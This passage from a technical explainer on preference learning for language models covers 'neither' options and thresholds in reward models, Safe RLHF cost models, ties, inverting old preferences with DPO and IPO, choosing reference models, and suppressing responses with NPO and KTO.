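The missing zero matters most when a system uses the reward model to choose a response. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which is highest, so the system returns a response even if all of them are bad. If only 1% of a model's responses to a prompt are acceptable, 32 attempts will contain no acceptable response 72% of the time, and the system will then return an unacceptable one.

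Rho and Lee (2025) argue in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that on such prompts a larger $N$ can even increase the number of bad responses that look good. The reward model's scores contain errors, so each additional bad candidate is another one it might overrate. This continues until $N$ is large enough to make an acceptable candidate likely.

### A box for "neither"

Rho and Lee's remedy begins with adding the outside option to the form that raters fill in. They model the choice with a method that the economist Daniel McFadden developed for consumer decisions. Each option has a value plus some random noise, and the rater picks whichever total is highest. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, and the outside option has a reward of 0, then for responses $y_1, \dots, y_J$

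$$P(y_i) = \frac{e^{R(y_i)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R(y_j)}}, \qquad P(\text{neither}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{R(y_j)}}$$

The 1 in the denominators is the outside option's own term, $e^0$. It makes the two pairs of rewards from earlier easy to tell apart:

| Rewards | A | B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| −2 and −3 | 11% | 4% | 84% |

In both rows, 73% of the raters who pick one of the responses pick A. Only the last column contains information about acceptability.

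It also fixes the level of the rewards, because dividing the two formulas gives $R(y_i) = \log P(y_i) - \log P(\text{neither})$. In the top row, A is 2.7 times as popular as "neither", and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. Training maximises the log-probability of the recorded choices. For a choice of response $y_i$, that is

$$R(y_i) - \log\Big(1 + \sum_j e^{R(y_j)}\Big)$$

When a rater chooses "neither", only the second part remains, and it lowers the reward of every response on the form. Rho and Lee then count a response as acceptable if $R > 0$, meaning that a rater offered only that response would accept it more often than reject it.

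The method relies on raters' actual rate of rejection. Suppose they choose "neither" 60% of the time and each response 20% of the time, and a developer discards rejections until all three choices are equally common. Every reward then comes out too high by $\log 3$, about 1.1, according to a formula that Rho and Lee take from 1977 work by Charles Manski and Steven Lerman. A response that should have scored −1 would score about 0.1 and pass.

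The formula for the probabilities also has a well-known weakness. It predicts that raters offered a single response with $R = 0$ will reject it half the time. If they are also offered a near-copy of that response, it predicts that they will reject both only a third of the time, although the copy gives them no real new option. Rho and Lee consider this approximation tolerable.

They tested the method on film reviews. They trained a small language model to write positive reviews and had it continue negative ones. A sentiment classifier replaced human judgement, and a continuation was acceptable if the classifier rated it more positive than negative. To simulate a rater, they added random noise to the scores of two continuations and to the zero for "neither", and recorded which came out highest. The reward model learned from 10,000 of these choices. The noise was large relative to the scores,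 which ran only from −1 to 1. By the formula, a simulated rater who saw two continuations with the worst possible score would still choose one of them 42% of the time.

Ordinary best-of-N behaved as predicted. As $N$ rose from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable continuations that the reward model scored above zero rose from 104 to 210. So knowing where zero lies isn't enough. Checking whether a score is above zero is reasonable for one response, but the highest of 32 noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. If 3% of responses to a difficult prompt score above zero, at least one in a batch of 32 will do so 62% of the time.

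Their answer is a threshold that rises with the number of attempts. Let $F(r)$ be the share of scores at or below $r$ on prompts where the model rarely succeeds. The threshold $\tau_N$ solves

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

This makes the best of $N$ attempts pass as rarely as a single attempt would pass a threshold of zero. In the configuration with the largest gain, the system writes 16 continuations and stops if the best exceeds 0.599. Otherwise it writes 16 more, and the best of all 32 must exceed 0.748.

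False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, a reduction of 70%. But the system also rejected 548 acceptable continuations, up from 74, and the share of acceptable ones that it accepted fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. That trade-off could make sense for a helpline that can hand difficult questions to a person, but less so for a system that can't. When Rho and Lee left the threshold at zero and used the two batches only to save time, the system ran about 23% faster and accepted 225 bad continuations.

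Both the baseline and the improved system used the same reward model, so the 70% measures the effect of the stricter threshold. It doesn't measure how much the "neither" label contributed, although a Bradley–Terry model would have had no meaningful zero from which to set a threshold. The simulated raters also made choices by exactly the process that the reward model assumes. The experiment therefore shows that the method works under its own assumptions, but human raters applying a written policy could behave quite differently.

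### Labels that developers discarded

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) let raters choose among six grades of preference, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, or select "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The researchers excluded the "neither" judgements from the training data. For the larger successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) removed a sample if even one of its three to five raters had chosen "neither". If each of five raters had an independent 10% chance of doing so, that rule would remove 41% of the samples.

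Discarding "neither" labels is sensible when training a Bradley–Terry model, because its loss has no term for them. It looks less sensible after a change of policy, because the dataset then lacks the clearest examples of raters rejecting both responses, and the reward model never learned what raters rejected outright. In Manski and Lerman's terms, discarding every "neither" is the extreme form of rebalancing, and it leaves the reward's zero point undefined.

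HelpSteer2's raters also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and those ratings can supply a level. A reward model that learns to predict ratings can't add a constant without throwing off every prediction. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matching models on groups of four rated responses, with and without the part of the loss that ties a prompt's average reward to its average rating. When selecting responses across prompts, the larger of their two models chose ones that people had rated 0.118 points higher on the 0 to 4 scale if it was trained with that part. Without it, the model ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better, getting 76.1% of pairs right instead of 75.3%, so the usual accuracy figure would have favored the model that was worse at judging levels.

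### A safety label for every response

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built a zero into a preference model two years before Rho and Lee, though only for safety. Their raters first marked each of two responses as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The safety labels and harmlessness rankings trained a cost model $C$, which gives more harmful responses higher scores.

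Let $y_+$ be the more harmful response of a pair and $y_-$ the less harmful one, and let $s(y)$ be $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_+) - C(y_-)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s(y_+)\,C(y_+)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s(y_-)\,C(y_-)\big)$$

Adding a constant to both costs doesn't change the Bradley–Terry term at the front. The other two terms push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with what is in effect an outside option, an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0.

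Because each response has its own label, the signs of the two costs can represent all four outcomes. If a rater rejects both responses as unsafe, both costs are positive, and the Bradley–Terry term still records which response is worse. Rho and Lee's form records less. If a rater picks A, we know the rater preferred A to both B and rejection, but the choice doesn't show whether B was also acceptable.

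In the first round of training, the cost model classified 96% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. In later rounds, after the researchers had added prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, its accuracy was about 85%. It was less accurate at ranking two responses by harmfulness, at 74 to 76% in each round. Dai and colleagues then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost at or below zero. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts had fallen from 53% to 2.5%. Much else changed between rounds, so this drop was not due to the cost model alone.

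They originally aimed to keep the cost of every response at or below zero, but constrained the average instead because they couldn't enforce a limit on every possible response. Nine responses with a cost of −1 can then offset one with a cost of 9, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls "safety compensation". Later papers have tightened the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs.

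SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, adds safety labels to DPO. As Cherednichenko and Klypa describe it, the method swaps the winner and loser if only the winner is unsafe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. The labels identify these double rejections, but the model learns nothing from them.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues against mixing rankings with labels. If two responses are both safe, the ranking still pushes the slightly riskier one towards a higher cost. A group of $k$ responses yields $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, so the paper argues that the comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero, and that five responses are enough.

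The objection applies only if the developer counts each label once per response. In the loss Dai and colleagues print, both responses' labels are counted again in every comparison. Suppose all $k$ responses are safe and training can set each cost freely. Each comparison pushes the highest cost, $C$, up with a strength of at most ½, because no other response has a higher cost. In the same comparison, that response's label pushes $C$ down with a strength of $\sigma(C)$, which is more than ½ whenever $C$ is above zero. The highest cost therefore can't settle above zero.

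Whatever the cause, the Safe RLHF cost model does misclassify some replies. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the model rated a harmless reply, to call a locksmith or wait, as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues prefer a classifier that learns only from safe and unsafe labels, and theirs agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. But Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier's scores as the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm. The two teams used different data and different ways of enforcing the limit, so it is hard to say which is right. The need to tell bad from worse is some reason to keep the rankings in old preference data.

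### Ties for lapsed preferences

A lapse calls for a different box, one for "no preference". Bradley–Terry has no room for it, but P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published an extension in 1967 that does, and Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, apply it to language models. It adds a number $\theta \geq 1$ that sets how readily raters declare a tie:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + \theta e^{r(B)}}$$

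The formula for B's chance of winning is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\theta = 1$ there are no ties, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. With $\theta = 2$ and equal rewards, A winning, B winning and a tie each have a probability of one third. At the same $\theta$, if A's reward is one point higher than B's, A wins 58% of the time, B wins 16%, and 27% are ties.

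These probabilities also depend only on the difference between the rewards, since adding a constant to both multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. A tie between two good responses therefore gives the same probabilities as a tie between two terrible ones, so a form for updating old preferences needs separate boxes for "both are fine" and "neither".

Liu and colleagues also show that if raters have to pick a winner and toss a coin whenever they see a tie, a Bradley–Terry model underestimates real differences. With $\theta = 2$ it learns a difference of 1 as 0.90, and with $\theta = 5$ as 0.58. A true tie is still a tie on average, but if only one rater judges each pair, the dataset records an arbitrary winner for each tie.

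Real raters may not choose at random between equally good responses. HelpSteer2 gave raters no "equally good" option so that they would have to pick a side. When two responses had received the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. HelpSteer2 also excluded the 22% of samples in which raters' preferences roughly cancelled out, so its training data lacks the pairs most like a lapse.

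Raters may be unable to choose because they are indifferent or because they care too much about both options. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) illustrate this with two versions of the trolley problem. One is a choice between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag, which nobody cares about, and the other is between one's mother and a thousand strangers. Only indifference resembles a lapse. In their simulations, a learner needed considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision, even if they didn't say which kind it was. There is less evidence from real raters. Human datasets with ties are scarce, so Liu and colleagues had language models label the ties in their data.

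### Whose zero?

The outside option and the safety label both require a line between acceptable and unacceptable. One objection is that this line varies with the context and the rater. A slightly inaccurate sentence may be fine in a poem and unacceptable in a reply about drug doses, and two raters may disagree about either case.

Rho and Lee handle differences between prompts well. They define $R(x,y)$ as a response's underlying value minus a threshold $C(x)$ that can differ for every prompt (this $C$ is unrelated to the cost model). The test $R > 0$ then requires a higher value for the question about doses than for the poem. They never estimate $C(x)$, because the test uses only the difference.

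That is enough to decide whether to send a response, but not to update old data. If the rewards for two responses fall from 1 and 0 to −2 and −3, the threshold for this prompt could have risen by three points, in which case every other response to the prompt has also lost three points, including those nobody has judged again. Or both responses could share a feature that the new policy forbids, like the homeopathic remedies for hay fever, while other responses are as good as before. The two rewards are the same in both cases, so the developer needs raters to judge more responses to the prompt to tell which happened.

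The reward model also has to predict the threshold for prompts that no rater has seen. Rho and Lee tested this only on film reviews, and results for ordinary reward models aren't encouraging. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts. For five of their six models, the cut-off kept 26 to 35% of the responses in the other half but 46 to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. None of the models had been trained with an outside option, so a model trained with one might do better.

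Differences between raters are harder to deal with. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the usual practice of averaging everyone's probabilities and fitting a single reward. Suppose half the raters place a response two points above the threshold and the other half place it two points below. Given a choice between that response and nothing, 88% of the lenient half accept it and 12% of the strict half do. The average is 50%, so the fitted reward is 0, which makes the response look borderline even though no rater considers it borderline.

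Disagreement on this scale may not be unusual. Dai and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about safety only 66.5% of the time, even with a list of harms to refer to. A developer could fit a separate threshold for each rater if the data recorded who made each choice, but would still have to decide whose threshold the chatbot should follow.

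## Inverting a preference with direct preference optimization

An inverted pair is still an ordinary preference pair, so a developer can swap its two labels and run DPO again. How much this changes the model depends on how strongly the model favoured the old winner, which the labels don't record, and on which frozen model the developer uses as the reference.

### The reversed loss

Let W be the old winner, such as the kind critique of the short story, and L the old loser, the blunt one. With the labels swapped, the DPO loss becomes

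$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\Delta(L) - \Delta(W)\big]$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is still the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model. Sen Sharma and colleagues use this loss for the inverted pairs in TRACE. (Their introduction calls it IPO, a related method with a different loss, but the equation they print is reversed DPO.)

To see what training does with it, differentiate. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the derivative of $m$:

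$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(L \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(W \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which raises L's log-probability relative to W's. The reference model affects only the weight in front of the square brackets, $\sigma(-m)$, which scales the pair's gradient, and not the direction inside them.

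If the model starts as a copy of its reference, $m$ is 0 and the weight is 0.5. The weight shrinks as $m$ grows. Since $\sigma(m) = e^{-\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}}$, the weight equals $1 - e^{-\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}}$, so it shrinks as the loss falls. At a loss of 0.1 the weight is about 0.095, and at a loss of 0.01 it is about 0.01.

The fading is useful, because *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) found that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate. But the weight depends on how far the model has moved from its reference, so it can fade when the model has moved a long way towards L but still gives W the higher probability.

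### How low the loss has to go

Chen and colleagues worked out exactly when the order flips. Differences between natural logarithms come in units called nats, and a lead of one nat means that one response is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as the other. Suppose the reference model favours the wrong response by $c$ nats. In an inversion the wrong response is W, so

$$c = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(W \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(L \mid x)}$$

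Their Theorem 4.1 then states that the trained model makes L at least as probable as W if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} \leq -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

For the proof, let $g = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(L \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(W \mid x)}$ be L's lead in the trained model. Writing out the two $\Delta$ terms gives $m = \beta(g + c)$. L is at least as probable as W exactly when $g \geq 0$, or equivalently $m \geq \beta c$. Because $-\log\sigma$ is decreasing, this holds exactly when the loss is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

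With $\beta = 0.1$, the theorem gives these values:

| W's lead in the reference model | W's odds against L | Loss at the flip | Weight at the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 nats | 148 to 1 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 20 nats | 485 million to 1 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 nats | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Whole responses easily reach even the larger odds, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. If W's tokens are on average 10% more probable than L's, W leads by about 20 nats after 200 tokens. Chen and colleagues noticed that the hardest pairs to flip in their data were much longer than the easy ones.

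The theorem gives the loss at which a pair flips, but it doesn't show that training can't reach that loss. If the pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so a flexible enough model would eventually flip any pair. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raises the loss threshold for a 50-nat lead back to 0.474, but training still has to undo all 50 nats.

In practice, competition between pairs can prevent a preference from inverting. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair whose rejected response started with a 50-nat lead has, when it is about to flip, about one seventy-fifth of the gradient weight of a pair that training has barely changed. Developers usually stop training when the loss on held-out data stops improving, even if such a pair has not flipped.

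### What training did in practice

In 2024 Chen and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B, three times each, using a dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. They followed 1,000 of the training pairs and checked whether each model ranked the two responses correctly. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had flipped. Much of the drop in loss came from pairs already in the right order, whose margins kept growing, and a few pairs went from right to wrong. The rankings improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

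This result is old and covers only small models and one dataset. It also didn't test inversion, because nobody had deliberately trained the reference models to favour the wrong responses. An earlier round of DPO would make W's lead larger and so harder to undo. But a preference that DPO taught through one general feature, such as kindness, might be easier to reverse than thousands of unrelated, accidental preferences about wording. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

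Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models and call it "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. They checked three reference models based on Llama-3-8B, and even the best aligned favoured the wrong response on about 45% of the training pairs, so picking a better reference doesn't remove the problem.

Their method, HyPO, changes one term in DPO. When the reference model favours the wrong response, HyPO treats it as neutral, so the weight is still 0.5 when the preference flips. Otherwise, HyPO is the same as DPO. In a matched comparison on Llama-3-8B, HyPO ordered 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly and DPO 55.9%, a modest gain that still left about two in five pairs in the wrong order.

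HyPO also pushes the model harder towards a mistake than DPO would when the new label is wrong and the reference model was right. This matters for old data because a developer who uses a program to relabel thousands of pairs will probably introduce some such mistakes.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty that is active only while the wrong response is still more probable than the right one. The penalty lowers the probability of a third text, which the reference model generates by always choosing its most probable next token. If the reference model follows the old policy, this text will often show the old behaviour, so penalizing it makes sense. But some of these texts may also comply with the new policy, so a developer would want to check them first.

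Other pairs can also stop an inversion. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has one parameter, and raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. When the data contained 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and 5 for each of the other two pairings, DPO gave the three responses probabilities of 47%, 21% and 32%, ranking the second response last even though it was the best. With 10 comparisons of each kind, the second response came first, at 48%. A language model has far more parameters, but many retained pairs could still outweigh a few inverted ones that rely on the same features.

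### Pairs from the current model

Chen and colleagues suggested on-policy training as a remedy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as response pairs written by the model being trained or a recent checkpoint of it. The theorem applies to these pairs too, since one response is usually more probable than the other. But the model writes both responses, so changing their relative odds is more likely to change what users see.

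The drawback is that someone has to judge the new responses. Fully online methods need a judge throughout training. To reduce that work, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* generates and judges one batch of responses beforehand, then mixes it with existing data. This would suit a policy change, because a program that can check old responses against the new policy can also check new ones.

Sen Sharma and colleagues chose not to sample from the model. They argue in their conference slides that samples give only a noisy snapshot of its behaviour, whereas the old dataset contains the preferences that shaped it. That is a good reason to use the old pairs to find out what the model learned, but a weaker reason to use only those pairs to change it.

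After an inversion, on-policy sampling may rarely produce the newly acceptable behaviour. If 1% of the model's responses comply with the new policy, only about 2% of sampled pairs will contain one response that complies and one that doesn't. In nearly all the rest, both responses fail. The previously rejected response is useful here because it supplies an example of the new behaviour that the model would seldom write itself.

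HyPO's experiments used fixed datasets, so they don't show whether on-policy training flips more pairs. The theory doesn't guarantee that on-policy training improves behaviour either. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that no theorem shows that lowering the DPO loss raises expected reward.

### Which frozen model to use as the reference

Rafailov and colleagues use the model from before preference training as the reference. A developer updating a model already trained with DPO could use either that original model or the current aligned model. TRACE uses the aligned model as a stable anchor.

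Suppose the original model favoured W by 5 nats and the earlier DPO added 30, so that the aligned model favours W by 35. Training starts from the aligned model in either case, so it has to move L up by 35 nats relative to W before the order flips. The choice of reference doesn't change that distance, but it changes how hard training pushes along the way. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| Reference | Weight at the start | Weight at the flip | Loss at the flip |
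|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Original model | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| No preference, as in HyPO | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

With the aligned model as the reference, $c$ is 35. The margin starts at 0 and the preference flips when it reaches 3.5, where the weight is $\sigma(-3.5) \approx 0.03$. With the original model as the reference, $c$ is 5. The margin starts at −3, because the model has already moved 30 nats in what is now the wrong direction, and the preference flips at 0.5, where the weight is $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$. The weight at the flip is therefore about 13 times as large with the original model as the reference.

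The reference model can also change where training ends. If raters disagree under the new norm and the data record their disagreement accurately, the optimum has a finite margin. By the formula for that optimum, L becomes more probable than W only if more than 97% of raters prefer it when the aligned model is the reference. With the original model as the reference, 62% is enough. If a program instead gives one verdict per pair, the data contain no disagreement, so the optimum has no finite margin and the reference affects only the path training takes.

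This seems a fairly strong argument for using the original model as the reference on inverted pairs. The counterargument is that the aligned model's other habits are worth protecting, which TRACE does by penalising any departure from the aligned model on the pairs it retains. A developer could do both, since each pair has its own term in the loss and the terms don't have to share a reference model.

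Research on choosing a reference mostly concerns cases where the reference already favors the preferred responses. *Pre-DPO* (2025) runs preference training once, then repeats it on the same data, using the resulting model as the reference to guide training. After an inversion, a reference trained on the old labels favors the responses that should now be rejected. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tried stronger models as references and found that they helped only in some pairings. Tulu-2-7B, for example, improved most with a Llama 3 model as its reference and didn't improve with a Mistral one.

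*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another option, which is to update the reference model during training. If the developer replaces it with the current model after every 7 nats of progress, the margin returns to zero each time, so the weight never falls below 0.33 and five rounds cover the 35 nats. But after the first replacement, the DPO loss no longer measures change from the aligned model, so the developer needs another way to preserve the aligned model's good behavior.

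### Three outcomes as targets for one margin

Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives training a definite stopping point. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) designed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* because DPO can overfit to labels that look unanimous. If every recorded comparison favours one response, as is always the case when a pair has only one label, the DPO optimum gives the other response a probability of zero, however large $\beta$ is.

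IPO instead asks for a fixed lead over the reference. Let $h = \Delta(W) - \Delta(L)$ be the number of nats by which training has moved the model towards W. For a pair that W wins, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = (h - t)^2, \qquad t = \frac{1}{2\tau}$$

where $\tau$, like $\beta$, sets how closely the model stays to the reference. In a test with three possible responses and no language model, DPO ended up always choosing the top response for every $\tau$ that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tried. IPO stayed near the reference when $\tau$ was large.

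Now suppose that a share $\alpha$ of judgements favours W and the rest favour L. The average loss is

$$\alpha (h - t)^2 + (1 - \alpha)(h + t)^2$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $h = (2\alpha - 1)\,t$. Three of the four outcomes are therefore values of one number:

- **Keep:** every judgement favours W, and the target is $+t$.
- **Lapse:** the judgements split evenly, and the target is 0.
- **Inversion:** every judgement favours L, and the target is $-t$.

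A developer can move a pair from keep to inversion by changing the target value of $h$, but no value of $h$ means "both rejected", because $h$, like the DPO margin, measures only the difference between the two responses.

This picture is exact when a prompt has only one pair of responses. With more responses, the target for any two of them depends on how often each one beats the others in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this feature of IPO to separate the effect of which responses people compare from the effect of the reference model.

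The targets all measure change from the reference, so the same target can have very different results. Take the earlier example, in which the aligned model favours W by 35 nats and the original model by 5, and set $\tau = 0.05$, so that $t$ is 10. If training reaches zero loss, W's final lead is:

| Outcome | Target | Aligned model as reference | Original model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | +10 | 45 nats | 15 nats |
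| Lapse | 0 | 35 nats | 5 nats |
| Inversion | −10 | 25 nats | −5 nats |

The middle row shows how letting a preference lapse can go wrong. With the aligned model as the reference, a target of zero preserves the old preference, so a developer who meant to withdraw the formatting rule would be training the model to keep favouring the formatted reply as strongly as before. The same target removes the 30 nats that DPO added if the reference is the original model.

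It leaves the original lead of 5 nats in place, which may have nothing to do with any norm, since shorter or more conventional texts tend to be more probable anyway. Dropping a formatting rule is no reason to make the two replies equally probable, so returning to the original lead seems more natural. A developer who did want equal probabilities could use a target of −5 from the original model or −35 from the aligned one.

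In the bottom row, an inversion with the aligned model as the reference reaches zero loss while W still leads by 25 nats. Chen and colleagues proved that, in general, zero IPO loss guarantees the wrong order if the reference favours the wrong response by more than $1/(2\tau)$ nats. Flipping a 35-nat lead would therefore require $\tau$ below 1/70. Chen and colleagues suggest setting a separate target for each pair, based on the reference model's lead. A developer can do this by measuring the 35-nat lead before training and setting a target change of 40 nats.

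The top row shows why it would be a mistake to switch every pair to the original model. A kept preference would shrink from 35 nats to 15.

### Likelihood order and what the model writes

All of this judges success by the relative probability of two fixed texts, but users never see those probabilities. A 200-token response with an average negative log-probability of one nat per token has a probability of about $e^{-200}$, so the model will practically never write that exact text, even if it is the more probable of the two. Success for users therefore depends on whether the preference learned from the pair generalizes to the texts the model does write.

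The new preference might carry over to new prompts without reversing how the model ranks the old pairs. A model could start giving blunt critiques of new stories while still assigning more probability to the kind critique in an old pair than to the blunt one. A model can also rank pairs correctly without having learned anything. Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked only 42% of one dataset's pairs correctly, so if a new policy inverted every label, its score would rise to 58% without any training.

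Chen and colleagues don't recommend likelihood order as a measure of quality, but they tested how it relates to win rate, the share of comparisons that the model wins. GPT-4 compared a Pythia model's responses to 500 prompts with the reference model's. Early in DPO training, the share of pairs in the right order and the win rate rose together. Later, the order kept improving while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still going down.

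They then varied the strength of the reference term in the loss and found that the two measures moved together when it was strong. They suspect that pushing the margin too far from the reference damages the writing ability a model gets from its original training. If so, a developer who keeps training until a 35-nat lead flips may get the right order but worse responses.

The two goals don't always conflict. In the matched comparison, the HyPO model ranked more pairs correctly than the DPO model, and its responses won 55.9% of head-to-head matchups. But GPT-4 judged those responses for general quality, and neither experiment tested whether a model had adopted a norm that reversed an old one.

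*Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs an example in which a lower DPO loss accompanies much worse answers. People slightly prefer response A to response B and consider C far worse than either. The starting model writes only A and B, so the training pairs contain only those two. A model that has learned to favour A over B, but nearly always writes C, has a lower loss than the starting model. A developer who inverts a preference therefore has to sample new responses from the updated model and judge them under the new norm, because they could not detect a switch to a response like C from the loss or from the model's ranking of the old pair.

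## Making both responses less likely

When a new policy rules out both responses in a pair, swapping the labels would still train the model towards a forbidden response. In the hay fever example, one reply described homeopathic remedies and the other named a drug and a dose, and the developer wants neither. The most direct solution is suppression, which lowers the probability of both responses without giving the model a better one. This can make both rare, though they may still be recoverable. But probabilities must add up to one, so the lost probability moves to other responses, and suppression doesn't determine which ones.

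### DPO without a winner

The standard method comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget parts of its training data, such as private or copyrighted text. A developer who wants a text forgotten has a bad example and no good one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, therefore took the DPO margin, $\beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$, and dropped the winner's term. Writing $y$ for the unwanted response, the negative preference optimization (NPO) loss is

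$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(y)\big)$$

The factor $2/\beta$ only rescales it. For a double rejection, a developer adds one such term for each response.

Dropping the winner has the same effect as comparing $y$ with an imaginary response whose probability always stays at its value under the reference model. That response has a reward of zero, and under Bradley–Terry, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta(y))$ is the probability that it beats $y$. NPO therefore treats $y$ like a response that a rater saw alone and rejected in favour of an outside option with zero reward.

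The derivative of $-\log\sigma(-u)$ is $\sigma(u)$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = 2\,\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Gradient ascent, an older unlearning method, minimises $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Its gradient is the same as NPO's, except that the weight is always 1. NPO's weight also starts at 1 if the model starts as a copy of its reference, but it shrinks as the response becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.54 after the response's log-probability has fallen by 10 nats, and once it is small it halves about every 7 nats. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

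The fading matters because a log-probability has no lower bound. Gradient ascent keeps pushing a response's probability down at full strength even after the model has effectively stopped producing it, and each push changes parameters that other responses depend on. For a simple classifier with nearly unrelated examples, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

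Their experiments with a language model fit this. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of them, aiming to match a model that had never seen those authors. When they tried to remove 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to that match after six steps, then got much worse. When they tried to remove 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed their test for forgetting while keeping most of the model's other abilities. Gradient ascent tended to produce repeated words or gibberish.

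When asked about authors it had been trained to forget, the NPO model answered in fluent sentences of the usual form but got the facts wrong. This counts as success in unlearning, because a model that had never heard of the authors would also make things up. The same behavior could be a failure after a policy change. For example, a chatbot that stops describing homeopathic remedies but invents another hay fever treatment has not adopted the new policy.

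### Labelling responses one at a time

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) can use good examples as well as bad ones, and it doesn't need them in pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, label each response desirable or undesirable. The loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

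The numbers $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two kinds of example. The reference point $z_0$ is meant to be the model's KL divergence from the reference model. Training uses a rough estimate of this divergence and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient.

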